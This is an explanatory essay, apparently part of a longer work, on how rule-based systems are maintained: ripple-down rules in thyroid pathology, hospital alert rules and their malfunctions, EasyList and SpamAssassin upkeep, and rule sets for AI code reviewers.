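Paul Compton, who worked on the system, and his colleagues reported that experts accepted about 96% of its comments at the start. Whenever an expert objected to a comment, the builders asked what was wrong and edited the rules. The rule base roughly doubled over the next few years, although most of the work concerned the last few per cent of cases. In one example they published, a short rule from 1984 grew within three years into a long string of conditions and exclusions. Each addition had made sense to the expert who asked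 for it, but it was hard to tell from the finished rule what any part was for, or which earlier patient would get a wrong comment if someone removed it.

XCON's rules changed largely because Digital kept releasing new products, whereas the Garvan system's subject, the thyroid gland, had not changed. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites a 1989 report by Compton and colleagues as evidence that a rule base may never settle even when its subject is stable, since there was always one more essential change to make. A team that plans for maintenance only when the facts change will therefore underestimate the work.

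Compton and Robert Jansen offered an explanation in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990). They argue that when we ask experts how they reached a conclusion, the experts justify it in a way that fits the situation, rather than report a mental process. A specialist who diagnoses an underactive thyroid might tell a student that one hormone is high. To a colleague who suspects that the patient is only recovering from another illness, the same specialist might mention a second hormone and the patient's history. Both answers are good, but it would be a mistake to write down the first as a general rule, because it was only an argument against the alternatives the student had in mind.

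### Ripple-down rules, step by step

If that is right, a rule should stay attached to the situation in which the expert gave it. Compton and Jansen's method for this is called ripple-down rules. Builders add exceptions to old rules but never edit them, and they store each rule with the case that prompted it.

1. The program gives a conclusion, and the expert says that it is wrong.
2. The program finds the rule that produced the conclusion and retrieves that rule's stored case.
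3. It shows the expert the differences between the stored case and the new one.
4. The expert gives the right conclusion and picks one or more differences that justify it.
5. The program makes these into an exception, attaches it at the point where the reasoning went wrong and stores the new case with it.

TSH is a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and T4 is a hormone the thyroid produces. In a simplified example, Patient A has high TSH and low T4, and the expert writes a first rule: if TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid.

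Patient B has high TSH but normal T4. The program reports an underactive thyroid, but the expert wants "mildly underactive". The program compares B with A, and the expert picks the normal T4 as the relevant difference. Patient C has the same results as B but takes thyroxine, a replacement for the missing hormone. The expert wants the comment "dose may be too low" and picks the medication as the relevant difference, so the program adds an exception to the exception.

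Patient D takes thyroxine as well, but has low T4. The exception for B doesn't apply, so the program never reaches the one beneath it and reports an underactive thyroid. The expert has to compare D with A and enter the thyroxine exception a second time. The result looks like this:

```
IF TSH is high: "underactive thyroid"                 (patient A)
    EXCEPT IF T4 is normal: "mildly underactive"      (patient B)
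        EXCEPT IF on thyroxine: "dose may be too low" (patient C)
    OTHERwise, IF on thyroxine: "dose may be too low" (patient D)
```

The expert must choose something that is true of the new patient and false of the stored one, so the correction can't change the result for the stored patient. The last rule doesn't affect A, since A takes no thyroxine, and the program never tests it on B or C. In XCON, by contrast, a small edit could change the behaviour of rules elsewhere. But the expert's choice protects only the cases that the program has stored, so an earlier patient whose record it didn't keep might now receive a different comment.

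### PEIRS and the costs of the method

PEIRS, a system at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, was the first large test. It wrote comments on laboratory results, including thyroid tests and blood gases. It went into routine use with about 200 rules. A pathologist then checked its reports as part of their normal work and corrected the wrong ones without a knowledge engineer. Compton and colleagues reported that the rule base passed 2,000 rules in about four years, that each rule took around three minutes to add, and that about 95% of the comments were right.

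At that rate, 2,000 rules take about 100 hours, or half an hour a week over four years. This excludes the time spent reading reports to find the errors, which the pathologist had to do anyway. The method would not work in a job where nobody checks the output, because nobody would find the errors that new rules are written to correct.

Patient D shows the main drawback, which is that the same piece of knowledge can end up in several branches, and the expert has to enter it each time a case reaches a branch that lacks it. Until then, the program keeps making a mistake that the expert believes is fixed. Repetition also makes general changes awkward. If the laboratory adopted a new test with a different normal range, or doctors changed their advice on thyroxine, someone would have to find every copy. And a tree of 2,000 exceptions is no better than MYCIN's rules as a textbook. It records which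 patient prompted each rule, which helps a maintainer, but "on thyroxine" only distinguishes one case from another and doesn't explain how the drug affects the hormones.

The early version could also give only one conclusion per case, which works better for interpreting a single test than for diagnosing a patient with two unrelated problems. Later versions allowed several.

### Would better interviews have been enough?

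A defender of interviewing could point to MYCIN, whose builders used interviews to make a system that matched specialists in a blinded test. It also seems that interviewers could have learned some of what the rules lacked by asking. Doctors know why they avoid tetracycline in children, but the first interviewers hadn't needed the reason. On this view, Compton and Jansen mistook the results of hurried questioning for a fact about experts.

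The plant disease study in *Knowledge Based Systems* supports the opposite conclusion. Michalski and Chilausky built one diagnostic system from rules an expert stated and another from rules a program derived from example cases. The derived rules gave better diagnoses, and the expert agreed that they were better. So a competent specialist had failed to state the best available rules, though a more skilful interviewer might have drawn them out.

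MYCIN's history also supports the defender less than it first seems to. The interviews worked because each one led to a program that the doctors could try on patients. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that experts criticise rules more easily with a specific case in front of them, and that the first versions of their rules were often too general. The Stanford group reached this view while it still considered interviewing the best method available. Companies that extract rules from reviewers' comments on code also start from specific cases.

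PEIRS doesn't settle the dispute about how experts think. Nobody built the same system from careful interviews for comparison, and ripple-down rules would help even if experts reported their reasoning perfectly and only forgot the exceptions. The cases support a more modest claim. Better interviews can recover reasons that an expert knows but was never asked for, such as the stained teeth. They are much less likely to produce the exception for patient D before patient D arrives, because neither the expert nor the interviewer has a reason to think of it.

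## Hospital alert rules that check doctors' orders

Later hospital systems avoided MYCIN's long question sessions by running their rules inside the electronic health record, which already held most of the facts the rules needed. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's allergies, test results and other drugs, and displays a warning if a rule's conditions are met. When someone opens a patient's chart, other rules suggest a test or vaccination that is due. This software is called clinical decision support.

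Doctors can usually override an alert and go ahead with the order, much as a programmer can merge code despite an AI reviewer's comments. Hospitals still depend on these rules. Every certified health record system in the US must include rule-based alerts, according to *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*.

### A standard language with local gaps

Hospitals give the same drugs for the same diseases, so it seems wasteful for each one to write its own rules. In 1989, experts from universities, government and industry met at a Columbia University retreat centre to design a common language for such rules. They named it the Arden Syntax after the venue, and it became an official standard in 1992. According to *Evolution of the Arden Syntax* (Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues, 2018), the designers wanted doctors to write and check rules themselves,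 and hospitals to exchange them with few changes.

An Arden rule is a text file called a medical logic module. One part records its author, date and version, and another contains the rule itself. A third explains what the rule is for and cites the research behind it, the kind of information Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules.

Take a rule from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often disturbs the thyroid, so the hospital wants patients on it to have a TSH test every year. In a simplified Arden style, the rule might look like this:

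```
data:    amiodarone_start := { local query: first order, drug code 40 }
         last_TSH         := { local query: date of latest TSH result }
evoke:   when someone opens the patient's chart
logic:   IF amiodarone_start is at least 1 year ago
         AND there is no TSH result from the past year
         THEN conclude true
action:  write "Suggest ordering a TSH test"
```

A rule could work in any hospital except for the text inside its curly braces, because hospitals stored their data in different ways and no common model of a patient record existed. The designers left each site to fill in the braces with its own queries. This made the language easy to adopt, but anyone who imported a rule had to rewrite part of it, which people in the field came to call the curly braces problem.

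The rewriting can involve more than looking up a code. Suppose a second hospital stores the date of each prescription but not the date treatment began. A query for the latest prescription would make a patient who renewed last month look new, and the alert would never fire for anyone who renewed regularly, even though the imported logic and the drug code were both correct. To avoid this mistake, the person filling in the braces has to understand both the rule's medical purpose and the local database.

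Hospitals employed programmers and knowledge engineers to turn doctors' expertise into modules, much as the MYCIN group had done, so doctors did not become the main authors. Jenders and colleagues, who worked on the standard, describe how these programmers asked for features they knew from other languages, such as loops and structured objects. The language became more powerful, and perhaps too complicated for doctors to write or inspect without special editing tools.

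Several large vendors built Arden into their products, but *Executing medical logic modules expressed in ArdenML using Drools* (2011) reported that Arden was still not widely used after nearly two decades. Its explanations included the difficulty of mapping local data, the complex syntax, the lack of a generally available compiler and the scarcity of decision support of any kind.

Even within one organisation, rules could be hard to move between systems. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* describes a health system with several rule editors, each tied to its own storage and program for running rules. One editor held 2,300 medication rules that were probably useful elsewhere, but someone had to copy them by hand to use them in other systems.

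### Sharing through a central service

A hospital can also avoid installing the rule by sending a patient's data to a central service, which returns advice. The Clinical Decision Support Consortium, a five-year project funded in 2008 by the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), chose this approach, according to the National Academies. The consortium got its service working at four sites with four different record systems, but Wright, Sittig and colleagues call the process "arduous" in *Lessons learned from implementing service-oriented clinical decision support at four sites*. Their advice includes accepting many variants of medical terminology, setting up a legal framework and assigning dedicated staff. Each site still had to do the work once done inside the curly braces, now by translating its data into a form the service could read.

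Most Dutch hospitals use the same set of drug rules, the G-standard, which a working group of the country's pharmacists is responsible for maintaining. In *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) explain that it lists each interaction as a pair of national product codes, with a severity level, a level of evidence and advice on what to do. Because the codes are national, hospitals have much less work to do matching the rules to their own codes. However, a rule that runs without local rewriting can still be a poor fit for the place that uses it. The G-standard was developed for patients outside hospital, and many of its warnings matter less in intensive care, where staff already monitor patients continuously.

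### What happened to CDS Connect

AHRQ's next attempt was CDS Connect, a public website where health systems could publish their rules and others could download them. It also had an authoring tool for people who weren't software engineers. AHRQ's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Connect* puts the cost at $15.9 million between September 2016 and August 2024. Contributors included the Veterans Health Administration. Community health centres were among those that tried CDS Connect's tools for managing cholesterol, diabetes and chronic pain.

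AHRQ knew it needed a longer-term source of support for CDS Connect. It held a competition in 2023 partly to find a business model, and in June 2024 it asked for ideas on a public-private partnership, as Healthcare Innovation's *AHRQ Explores Public/Private Partnership to Sustain CDS Connect* (2024) reported. The project spent its eighth year mainly on maintenance and updates, according to AHRQ's *CDS Connect 2024 Final Report* (2024).

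The website went offline on 28 April 2025. AHRQ said in its notice that the programme was realigning with new federal and agency policies. In the same month the government dismissed nearly all of the agency's grants staff, according to *What is Happening at AHRQ?* (2026), an account by FABBS, a federation of scientific societies. The notice doesn't mention those cuts, but an agency that had just lost so many staff was unlikely to save the site.

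AHRQ had closed a popular shared resource before. In July 2018 it took down the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a free database of clinical guidelines that had about 200,000 visitors a month and had cost $1.2 million to run the previous year (Advisory Board, 2018). In both cases, many organisations used a resource that depended on a single funder's budget.

Part of CDS Connect has survived. HL7, the standards body that has maintained Arden since 1998, now hosts a "Community Edition" that includes CQL Studio, a set of tools for writing and testing rules in a newer standard language. In *CQL Studio v1 download now available*, Lee (2026) announced in March that anyone could download it and run it on a laptop. Lee (2026) reported in *What's New* that a second version was gaining features by August. Both announcements are about software for writing rules, and neither shows that hospitals are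 contributing rules again or that anyone is checking the old ones.

### How often doctors override alerts

Once rules are running, the most common complaint is too many alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses in the studies judged whether overrides were appropriate, based on patients' charts and published guidelines. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

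These wide ranges partly reflect differences between kinds of alert. In one outpatient study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts, and the judges considered 92% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode only 60% of drug-interaction alerts, but the judges considered just 12% of those overrides appropriate. That is about 6 inappropriate overrides per 100 allergy alerts and 53 per 100 interaction alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would therefore have worried about the wrong alerts. The same caution applies to AI code reviewers, whose comments programmers often ignore.

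Results for the same kind of alert also vary between hospitals. Judges considered none of the overrides of interaction alerts appropriate in one intensive care study, and 82% in another. Two judges within a study usually agreed closely, but each study had its own criteria, so some of the variation may come from the criteria rather than from the doctors.

An alert can be useful even when a doctor appropriately overrides it. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding was "will monitor". A doctor who keeps a risky combination but orders extra blood tests because of the warning has benefited from the alert. Another common reason, "patient tolerated before", suggests that the rule didn't account for something already in the record. A hospital could fix many of these alerts by adding a condition to the rule.

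The main worry is alert fatigue, in which frequent irrelevant warnings lead people to dismiss relevant ones too. Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug effects, and all five reported more of them when people overrode alerts inappropriately.

### A trial of showing fewer alerts

If alert fatigue does harm, removing low-value alerts should make the others more effective. Bakker and colleagues designed a trial to test this in nine Dutch intensive care units. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists assessed drug interactions from the G-standard through a questionnaire and a meeting. The panel kept an alert if doctors should always avoid the drug combination or if the combination required monitoring beyond what intensive care patients normally receive. The researchers turned off the alerts the panel rejected.

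The units switched to the shorter list one at a time, in random order, so researchers could compare patients before and after each switch while other units had not yet changed. The trial included 9,887 patients. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations relative to all the drugs given (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

This trial is better evidence than a survey of doctors' annoyance with alerts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing alerts. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so for them the switch added alerts. Every unit also received training and two reports on its own prescribing before the switch. The trial supports a combined policy of choosing alerts with local specialists, showing only those alerts and explaining them to the staff. Its main outcome was risky drug combinations,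 not injuries to patients.

### An alert that stopped firing

Excess alerts are easier to notice than missing ones. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the amiodarone rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital issued too few alerts.

1. In November 2009 the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, which continued to look for 40.
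2. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still fired for them. New patients received the new code, which the rule didn't recognise.
3. For the first year this made no difference, because the alert only applied to people who had taken the drug for at least a year.
4. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new one took their place.
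5. In February 2013 Adam Wright, the lead author, was demonstrating the record system and chose this alert as an example. It failed to fire for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day.

The fault had lasted more than three years. To estimate its effect, the researchers fitted a model to the days when the alert worked properly, allowing for weekends and for gradual growth in the number of alerts. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but the system produced 23,519, about 29% fewer.

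The rule's medical content stayed correct, and the program applied it as written. The failure was mainly organisational, because the people who changed the code had no reliable way to find out which rules used it or to tell the people in charge of those rules. In the Arden version, code 40 is inside the curly braces, the part of a rule that makes it hard to move to another hospital. That part can also break when something changes at the rule's own hospital. A skill for an AI reviewer can also become outdated without anyone noticing.

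### Three more faults and a survey

After the demonstration, the team graphed the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and investigated three more malfunctions in detail. The table counts alerts rather than patients, since one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed | 9,774 missing alerts in just over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
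| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days | From the graphs, after the alert had resumed |
| Many reminders at once | A software upgrade changed how the program handled variables | 859,182 extra alerts in a few days | Users complained immediately |
| Aspirin or similar drugs for heart disease | A separate drug classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days | Users complained almost immediately |

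The stray conditions in the lead rule concerned sex and smoking status but didn't specify values to match. The program treated both as false, so the rule could never fire. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four continued to work, which would have made the gap harder to notice. The hospital required staff to log every rule change, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006. The automatic record of edits was also faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had contained. They never found out why someone had added the conditions, though an engineer may have opened the wrong rule.

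After a software upgrade, alerts in a healthy two-month-old boy's chart recommended a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. The programmers had meant the upgrade to make the code easier to maintain and did not expect it to change any alerts.

Looking up drug codes in a central list, the obvious remedy for the amiodarone fault, protects a rule against changes to the codes but makes it dependent on the list. The heart disease rule failed for this reason. It referred to classes of drugs instead of individual codes, and a separate service kept the classes up to date. After a server restart, the service reported that the classes were empty, so the rule treated every patient as if they were not taking aspirin or any similar drug.

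Wright and colleagues also sent a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 11 reported four or more a year. Software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields were the most common causes, with 18 mentions each. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, nine from continuing tests, and six from reports on the alerts' performance. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached a user.

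The respondents were volunteers, so these figures don't show how common malfunctions are across US hospitals. They also cover only the faults that somebody noticed. Users at Brigham and Women's complained quickly about extra alerts but not about missing ones, so a hospital that relies on complaints will probably undercount failures that stop alerts from appearing. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar malfunction patterns at other organisations with other record systems.

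### Owners, reviews and retirement

Hospitals have responded by assigning responsibility for rules after launch as well as before it. At NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, staff used to review alerts only when the need arose and kept the inventory in a spreadsheet. *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19* describes the replacement, a database that sends owners the firing rates of their alerts and requests for documented reviews. A committee can see which reviews are outstanding. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) describe the Mayo Clinic's process, which also assigns owners and includes a subcommittee, monitoring dashboards and three-month follow-up reports.

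Hospitals often review new alerts more carefully than old ones. Staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* praised how their hospital approved new alerts. The hospital involved the people who would see them and first ran each alert in "silent mode", recording when it would fire without showing it to anyone. Yet it changed or retired few of its existing alerts.

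In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center began a programme called Clickbusters, which recruited clinicians to review old alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, 2022) reports that two rounds covered 84 alerts and cut the number of times alerts fired each week by more than 70,000, or 15.43%, which implies a starting level of roughly 450,000. Clinicians can therefore remove many interruptions by reviewing a fairly short list of alerts, but these figures don't measure whether patients were better or worse off.

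Indiana University Health checked for harm as it turned off alert rules. It started with about ten, watched the effects for a month with its quality and safety teams, saw no problems and moved on to groups of up to about 30, according to Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns*. It kept some of the other alerts as sidebar messages that don't interrupt anyone. A month is long enough to notice a missed diet order, but it would be too short for a rule like the amiodarone one, where the harm from a missed test might take years to appear.

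The evidence for monitoring comes mostly from the faults themselves. A graph of firing rates made the lead alert's disappearance obvious, and an automatic check could have detected it within days. The amiodarone alert would have been much harder to catch because its firing rate didn't change for a year and then declined gradually. Wright and colleagues therefore also recommend retesting rules after every rule change and major upgrade, and using tools that show which rules a code change will affect.

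Even a retest can miss a fault if it uses an old test patient. A test patient created before November 2009 would have kept code 40, so the amiodarone alert would have passed every test. To find the fault, a tester had to enter a new patient after the code changed and give the drug a start date more than a year in the past.

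## EasyList and SpamAssassin, rules maintained by volunteers

Hospitals pay people to maintain their alert rules, but EasyList, a list of rules for blocking web advertisements, and SpamAssassin, an email filter, rely mainly on volunteers, and any user can report a mistake. No expert system had so many people who could notice its errors. XCON's original support group had 12 members, whereas more than 173 million devices were using EasyList in January 2019, according to *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019).

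### How an EasyList rule works

When a browser opens a page, it sends a separate request for each image and script, often to other companies' servers. An ad blocker compares the address of each request with the rules in EasyList before the browser sends the request. The rule `/images/ad/*`, for example, blocks any address that contains "/images/ad/".

Suppose a shop keeps the icon for its menu in a folder with that name. The rule would block the icon, so an EasyList editor could add an exception, which starts with two @ signs: `@@||shop.example/images/ad/menu.png`. The ad blocker then handles each request as follows:

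1. It lets some requests through automatically, such as the one for the page itself.
2. It checks the exceptions. If one matches, the browser sends the request.
3. It checks the blocking rules. If one matches, the browser doesn't send the request.
4. If nothing matches, the browser sends the request.

XCON's engine preferred the more specific of two rules, but in EasyList an exception overrides a blocking rule however broad the exception is. One exception, `@@||redtube.com*/adframe.js`, allowed a script on a video site. The asterisk stands for any text, so the exception also matched an address that began with "redtube.com.umamdmo.com", a domain with a different owner, and ended in "/adframe.js". Alrizah and colleagues found that the news site jpost.com used such an address to show ads. EasyList's editors added the exception in January 2014 and discovered the abuse in November 2016.

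EasyList also has rules that hide parts of a page, such as a banner, after the browser has loaded them. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018), in *Who Filters the Filters*, counted 71,217 rules, of which about 47% blocked requests, 44% hid parts of pages and 9% were exceptions.

### Who decides

Anyone can report a missed ad or a broken site to EasyList by email, on a forum or on GitHub, but only the list's authors can accept a rule. EasyList currently names four: Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718. The team prefers a description of the problem to a ready-made edit, because it has to look at the site anyway. When Snyder and colleagues studied EasyList, its forum had more than 6,000 registered members, but five people had made 77% of the changes to the list.

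The same authors decide on removals. A company that wants a rule removed has to identify it and explain why it shouldn't be there, and EasyList warns that it won't rush any decision or act on a company's word alone. Digiday's *Just four dudes* describes a rule that hid the car listings on Autotrader UK. The company would have had to change hundreds of thousands of pages to avoid the rule, so it asked for an exception. One author wanted the company to change its own code instead, and the dispute lasted nearly a week. EasyList has no procedure that gives site owners a say, such as requiring agreement between people on opposing sides.

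### How many of the rules do anything

Snyder and colleagues, two of whom worked for the browser maker Brave, measured how often EasyList's rules applied to ordinary pages. They chose the 5,000 most popular websites and another 5,000 at random from the rest of the top million. Every day for 74 days in 2018, an automated browser opened each site's front page and up to three pages linked from it. The browser recorded every request without blocking any, and the researchers checked the requests against that day's EasyList. They left out the rules that only hide parts of pages.

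Over the whole study, 9.84% of the blocking rules and exceptions matched at least one request, and only about 5% did on an average day. The most useful rules tended to be old and general. A 2010 rule for ".com/ads/" matched 748,330 times. The editors added 2,202 rules during the study, but only about 9% of them matched a request, and those were used about a tenth as often as the older rules in use.

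Snyder and colleagues also examined nine years of edits, during which editors added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146. Half of the removed rules had been in the list for more than 3.8 years. Alrizah and colleagues give much higher totals for almost the same period, 534,020 additions and 448,479 removals. They compared individual versions of the list and sometimes counted the same rule more than once, while Snyder and colleagues compared the list from one day to the next. The larger totals suggest that editors often replace rules as part of maintaining the list. Both studies found that the list still grew steadily, to more than 70,000 rules.

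Volunteers add more rules than they remove, a habit that also appears in public skills for AI agents. One reason is that someone annoyed by an ad can report it when a rule is missing, but a rule that does nothing annoys nobody. Removing a rule also takes more work than adding one, because an editor can write a rule after looking at one page, but can't be sure a rule is useless without checking every site that might need it.

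Advertisers make the imbalance worse by changing addresses. From September 2016 until Alrizah and colleagues' study, EasyList added 8,541 domains belonging to an ad network called PopAds and removed 38. Some ad networks generated new domains at random, and the EasyList community ran programs to detect these domains. In many cases EasyList blocked a domain on the day it became active, and traffic to it stopped within days, but the rule stayed in the list.

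### A defence of rarely used rules

A rule that did nothing in this study may still be useful. The random sample covered only about 0.5% of the less popular sites in the top million, so a rule written for one of those sites almost certainly had no chance to match. The automated browser also never logged in, and it ran from Amazon's servers, which some websites block. Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every blocked request as equally valuable, although a rule that rarely matches might stop something especially harmful. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, has no newer measurement and repeats the finding as "roughly 90% of EasyList's rules are never triggered", which is more than the study can show.

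Snyder and colleagues also tested an ad blocker that used only the 3,259 rules most likely to matter. It was faster, but the browser contacted nearly 18,000 more outside servers over the 10,000 sites. The shorter list also lacked many of the exceptions in the full list, which increased the risk of blocking legitimate content.

Their alternative was to check the short list first and the remaining rules in the background, after the browser had sent the request. If a background rule matched, the program moved it to the short list, so an unwanted request got through only once. The program moved 186 rules this way during the test. This method caught over 99% of what the full list did and, by their estimate, cut the delay before each request by 62.5%. An ad blocker can therefore keep tens of thousands of rarely used rules without slowing down much. A long instruction file for an AI reviewer is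 more of a problem, because the model has to read all of it every time.

Stale exceptions need deleting, however, because they can do harm. In 2010 EasyList added an exception for shackvideo.com. The domain's registration lapsed in May 2016, and someone else then used it to deliver ads that EasyList let through. The editors noticed in January 2017. They cleared out dead exceptions by hand every two or three months, but they had no system for tracking what happened to the domains.

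### How long mistakes last

Alrizah and colleagues matched forum reports to the edits that resolved them. They also used archived web pages to work out when a rule first broke a site.

| | Wrongly blocked content | Missed ads |
|---|---|---|
| Forum topics, 2009 to 2018 | 5,272 | 17,968 |
| Time before anyone reported it | More than a month in over half of cases | Not measured |
| Average time from report to fix | 2.09 days | 6.05 days |

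A fix reached users when their ad blocker next downloaded EasyList, which originally happened every four days and later became daily in Adblock Plus. Most of the delay in correcting wrongly blocked content therefore usually came before anyone reported the error to EasyList. Visitors may not realise that their ad blocker has broken a page. In the Autotrader case, dozens of visitors complained to the company, whose staff had to work out that EasyList was responsible.

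The average repair times somewhat understate how long the editors took, because they include only reports that the researchers could link to a fix. About 29% of the topics on missed ads received no reply. Many reports were of little use. Among the missed-ad reports that editors rejected, 63% had too little detail, and about 8% came from people whose computers had malware that inserted the ads.

The crowd's reports covered more than 12,000 websites, far more than four people could have checked. But users tested the rules only after their release. About two-thirds of the wrongful blocks that the researchers reproduced came from flaws in EasyList's rules, often because a rule was too general. In the rest, a site's designers had used a name that EasyList already blocked.

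### Too few maintainers

More reports don't help if nobody has time to deal with them. uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, uses EasyList along with its own rules. Its *uAssets* welcomes anyone's contributions and lets people who prove valuable edit the rules directly. But WinFuture's *Eklige Anti-Nutzer-Seite* (2026) reported that the team stopped actively adapting its rules for Facebook in August 2026 because the effort had become too great. Facebook has staff to keep changing its pages, and volunteers had to respond to each change.

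EasyList has also struggled to distribute its rules. AdGuard's *EasyList is in trouble and so are many ad blockers* reports that badly written browsers downloaded the list so often that they overwhelmed its servers. EasyList's host then limited the traffic, which kept many ad blockers from getting updates. AdGuard, which makes a competing product, avoided the problem by keeping copies of the list on its own servers.

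Some catalogues of blocklists try to exclude abandoned projects. *What Blocklists Can Be Added Here* requires at least ten updates a month and a place for complaints, and calls for removing any list that goes unsupported for a year. These requirements address abandoned lists, but not old rules in active ones. The update quota could even encourage maintainers to add unnecessary rules.

### How SpamAssassin reaches a verdict

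An EasyList rule can block a request on its own. SpamAssassin instead gives each rule a score and treats a message as spam if the total score of the rules it matches reaches a threshold. On 1 January 2010, Sebenste (2010) asked other system administrators about a legitimate message that had scored 5.2 against a threshold of 5.0. A rule about dates had added 3.4 points, without which the message would have scored only 1.8, for having a subject line in capitals.

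Adding scores means that no single weak sign has to decide whether a message is spam, but it works badly when two rules detect the same thing. SpamAssassin had another rule for dates in the future. A user pointed out in Apache SpamAssassin's *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX* that the two rules together added between 4.6 and 7.3 points, depending on the configuration. A wrong date alone could therefore get a message marked as spam. MYCIN had the same weakness when two of its rules relied on the same guess about how an infection had entered the body.

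### The date rule of January 2010

Spammers sometimes put a false date on a message, so a contributor had written a rule to catch dates far in the future:

```
header FH_DATE_PAST_20XX  Date =~ /20[1-9][0-9]/  [if-unset: 2006]
```

The pattern matches "20", then a digit from 1 to 9, then any digit, which covers every year from 2010 to 2099. If a message had no date, SpamAssassin used 2006, which doesn't match. The rule worked as intended until the end of 2009, after which nearly every new message matched it.

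The project had known about the problem for over a year:

1. Fourteen months beforehand, someone warned in the discussion of the two overlapping rules that this one would start to match legitimate mail. They recommended fixing it early, because many people never update the copy that comes with their operating system.
2. In the summer of 2009, a developer changed the 1 in the pattern to a 2, so that the rule would start at 2020. This corrected the development version.
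3. Nobody sent the correction to the update service for version 3.2, which people were actually running.
4. On 1 January 2010, the rule began to add more than 3 points to almost all mail in many installations. With 3.4 extra points, a message needed only 1.6 more to count as spam.
5. Users reported the fault that day, and the project released the correction at about 19:00 UTC. O'Shea (2010), in *NOTICE*, apologised on the project's behalf and explained how to update or disable the rule.

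The crowd had warned of the problem long in advance and reported the failure within hours, but no one was responsible for making sure that a finished correction reached users. One developer admitted in Apache SpamAssassin's *FH_DATE_PAST_20XX scores on all mails dated 2010 or later* (2010) that the team had "thoroughly dropped the ball". The program applied the rule exactly as written. A better rule or a prompt release of the correction would have prevented the failure.

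The rule would have looked excellent in tests on any collection of real mail from before 2010, because almost no legitimate message had a date that matched. To catch the error, a tester needed to try a message dated 2010, much as the hospital in Boston needed a test patient with the new drug code.

The emergency repair kept the same design and only postponed the problem to 2020, as several users noticed. A lasting repair would compare a message's date with the current date, and SpamAssassin already had a function for this. The developers opened a separate report about removing the rule, and one of them began testing replacements based on that function. In one day's results from Apache SpamAssassin, one candidate matched about 0.09% of spam and no legitimate mail.

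The update also couldn't reach every copy of the old rule. Another popular set of SpamAssassin rules included it, so a user could install the correction and still load the faulty version from that set. Word to the Wise's *SpamAssassin Problems* (2010) pointed out that commercial spam filters also used SpamAssassin's rules and would need separate updates. One administrator had the corrected file by 9 January but was still losing legitimate mail, because the program that had loaded the old rule needed a restart. In April, Holton (2010) described to an Ubuntu mailing list weeks of puzzling over the same fault on a system that seemed up to date, but whose settings left out the source of the correction.

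## Company rule sets for AI code review

EasyList's editors depended on strangers to tell them what to block and what their rules had broken. A software company has a better source of review rules in the thousands of comments its engineers have written on one another's pull requests. Each comment is attached to the lines of code that prompted it. Several companies now turn these comments into rules for an AI reviewer.

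General-purpose reviewers give them a reason to. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, examined 31,073 comments that CodeRabbit, a popular commercial AI reviewer, had made in 239 projects and that developers had answered. The developers rejected 56.3% of them and accepted 36.4%. Where CodeRabbit commented on how easy the code would be to maintain, they rejected 31.6% of the comments for not fitting the way the project writes code, and another 25.1% as invalid. (CodeRabbit made about ten times as many comments in these projects, and most got no reply, so the overall acceptance rate could be quite different.)

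Local rules seem to help. Experienced developers at HiThink Research, a company in Hangzhou, wrote 140 rules for Java code. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *SGCR* that developers adopted 117 of 279 comments (42%) from a reviewer with these rules, compared with 55 of 248 (22%) from the same model without them. The rules may not account for the whole difference, because the system that used them also ran the model several times and merged the results, and the baseline did not.

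Wang and colleagues also warn that a model given a list of rules may treat it as a checklist and miss problems the rules don't cover, and sometimes even ones they do. Their system therefore reviews the code a second time without the rules, then looks up rules relevant to any problems it suspects. Adoption fell to 37% when they removed this step. But adoption measures only the comments a reviewer makes, so it can't show how many problems the model misses by using the rules as a checklist.

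### A stale rule that nobody could edit

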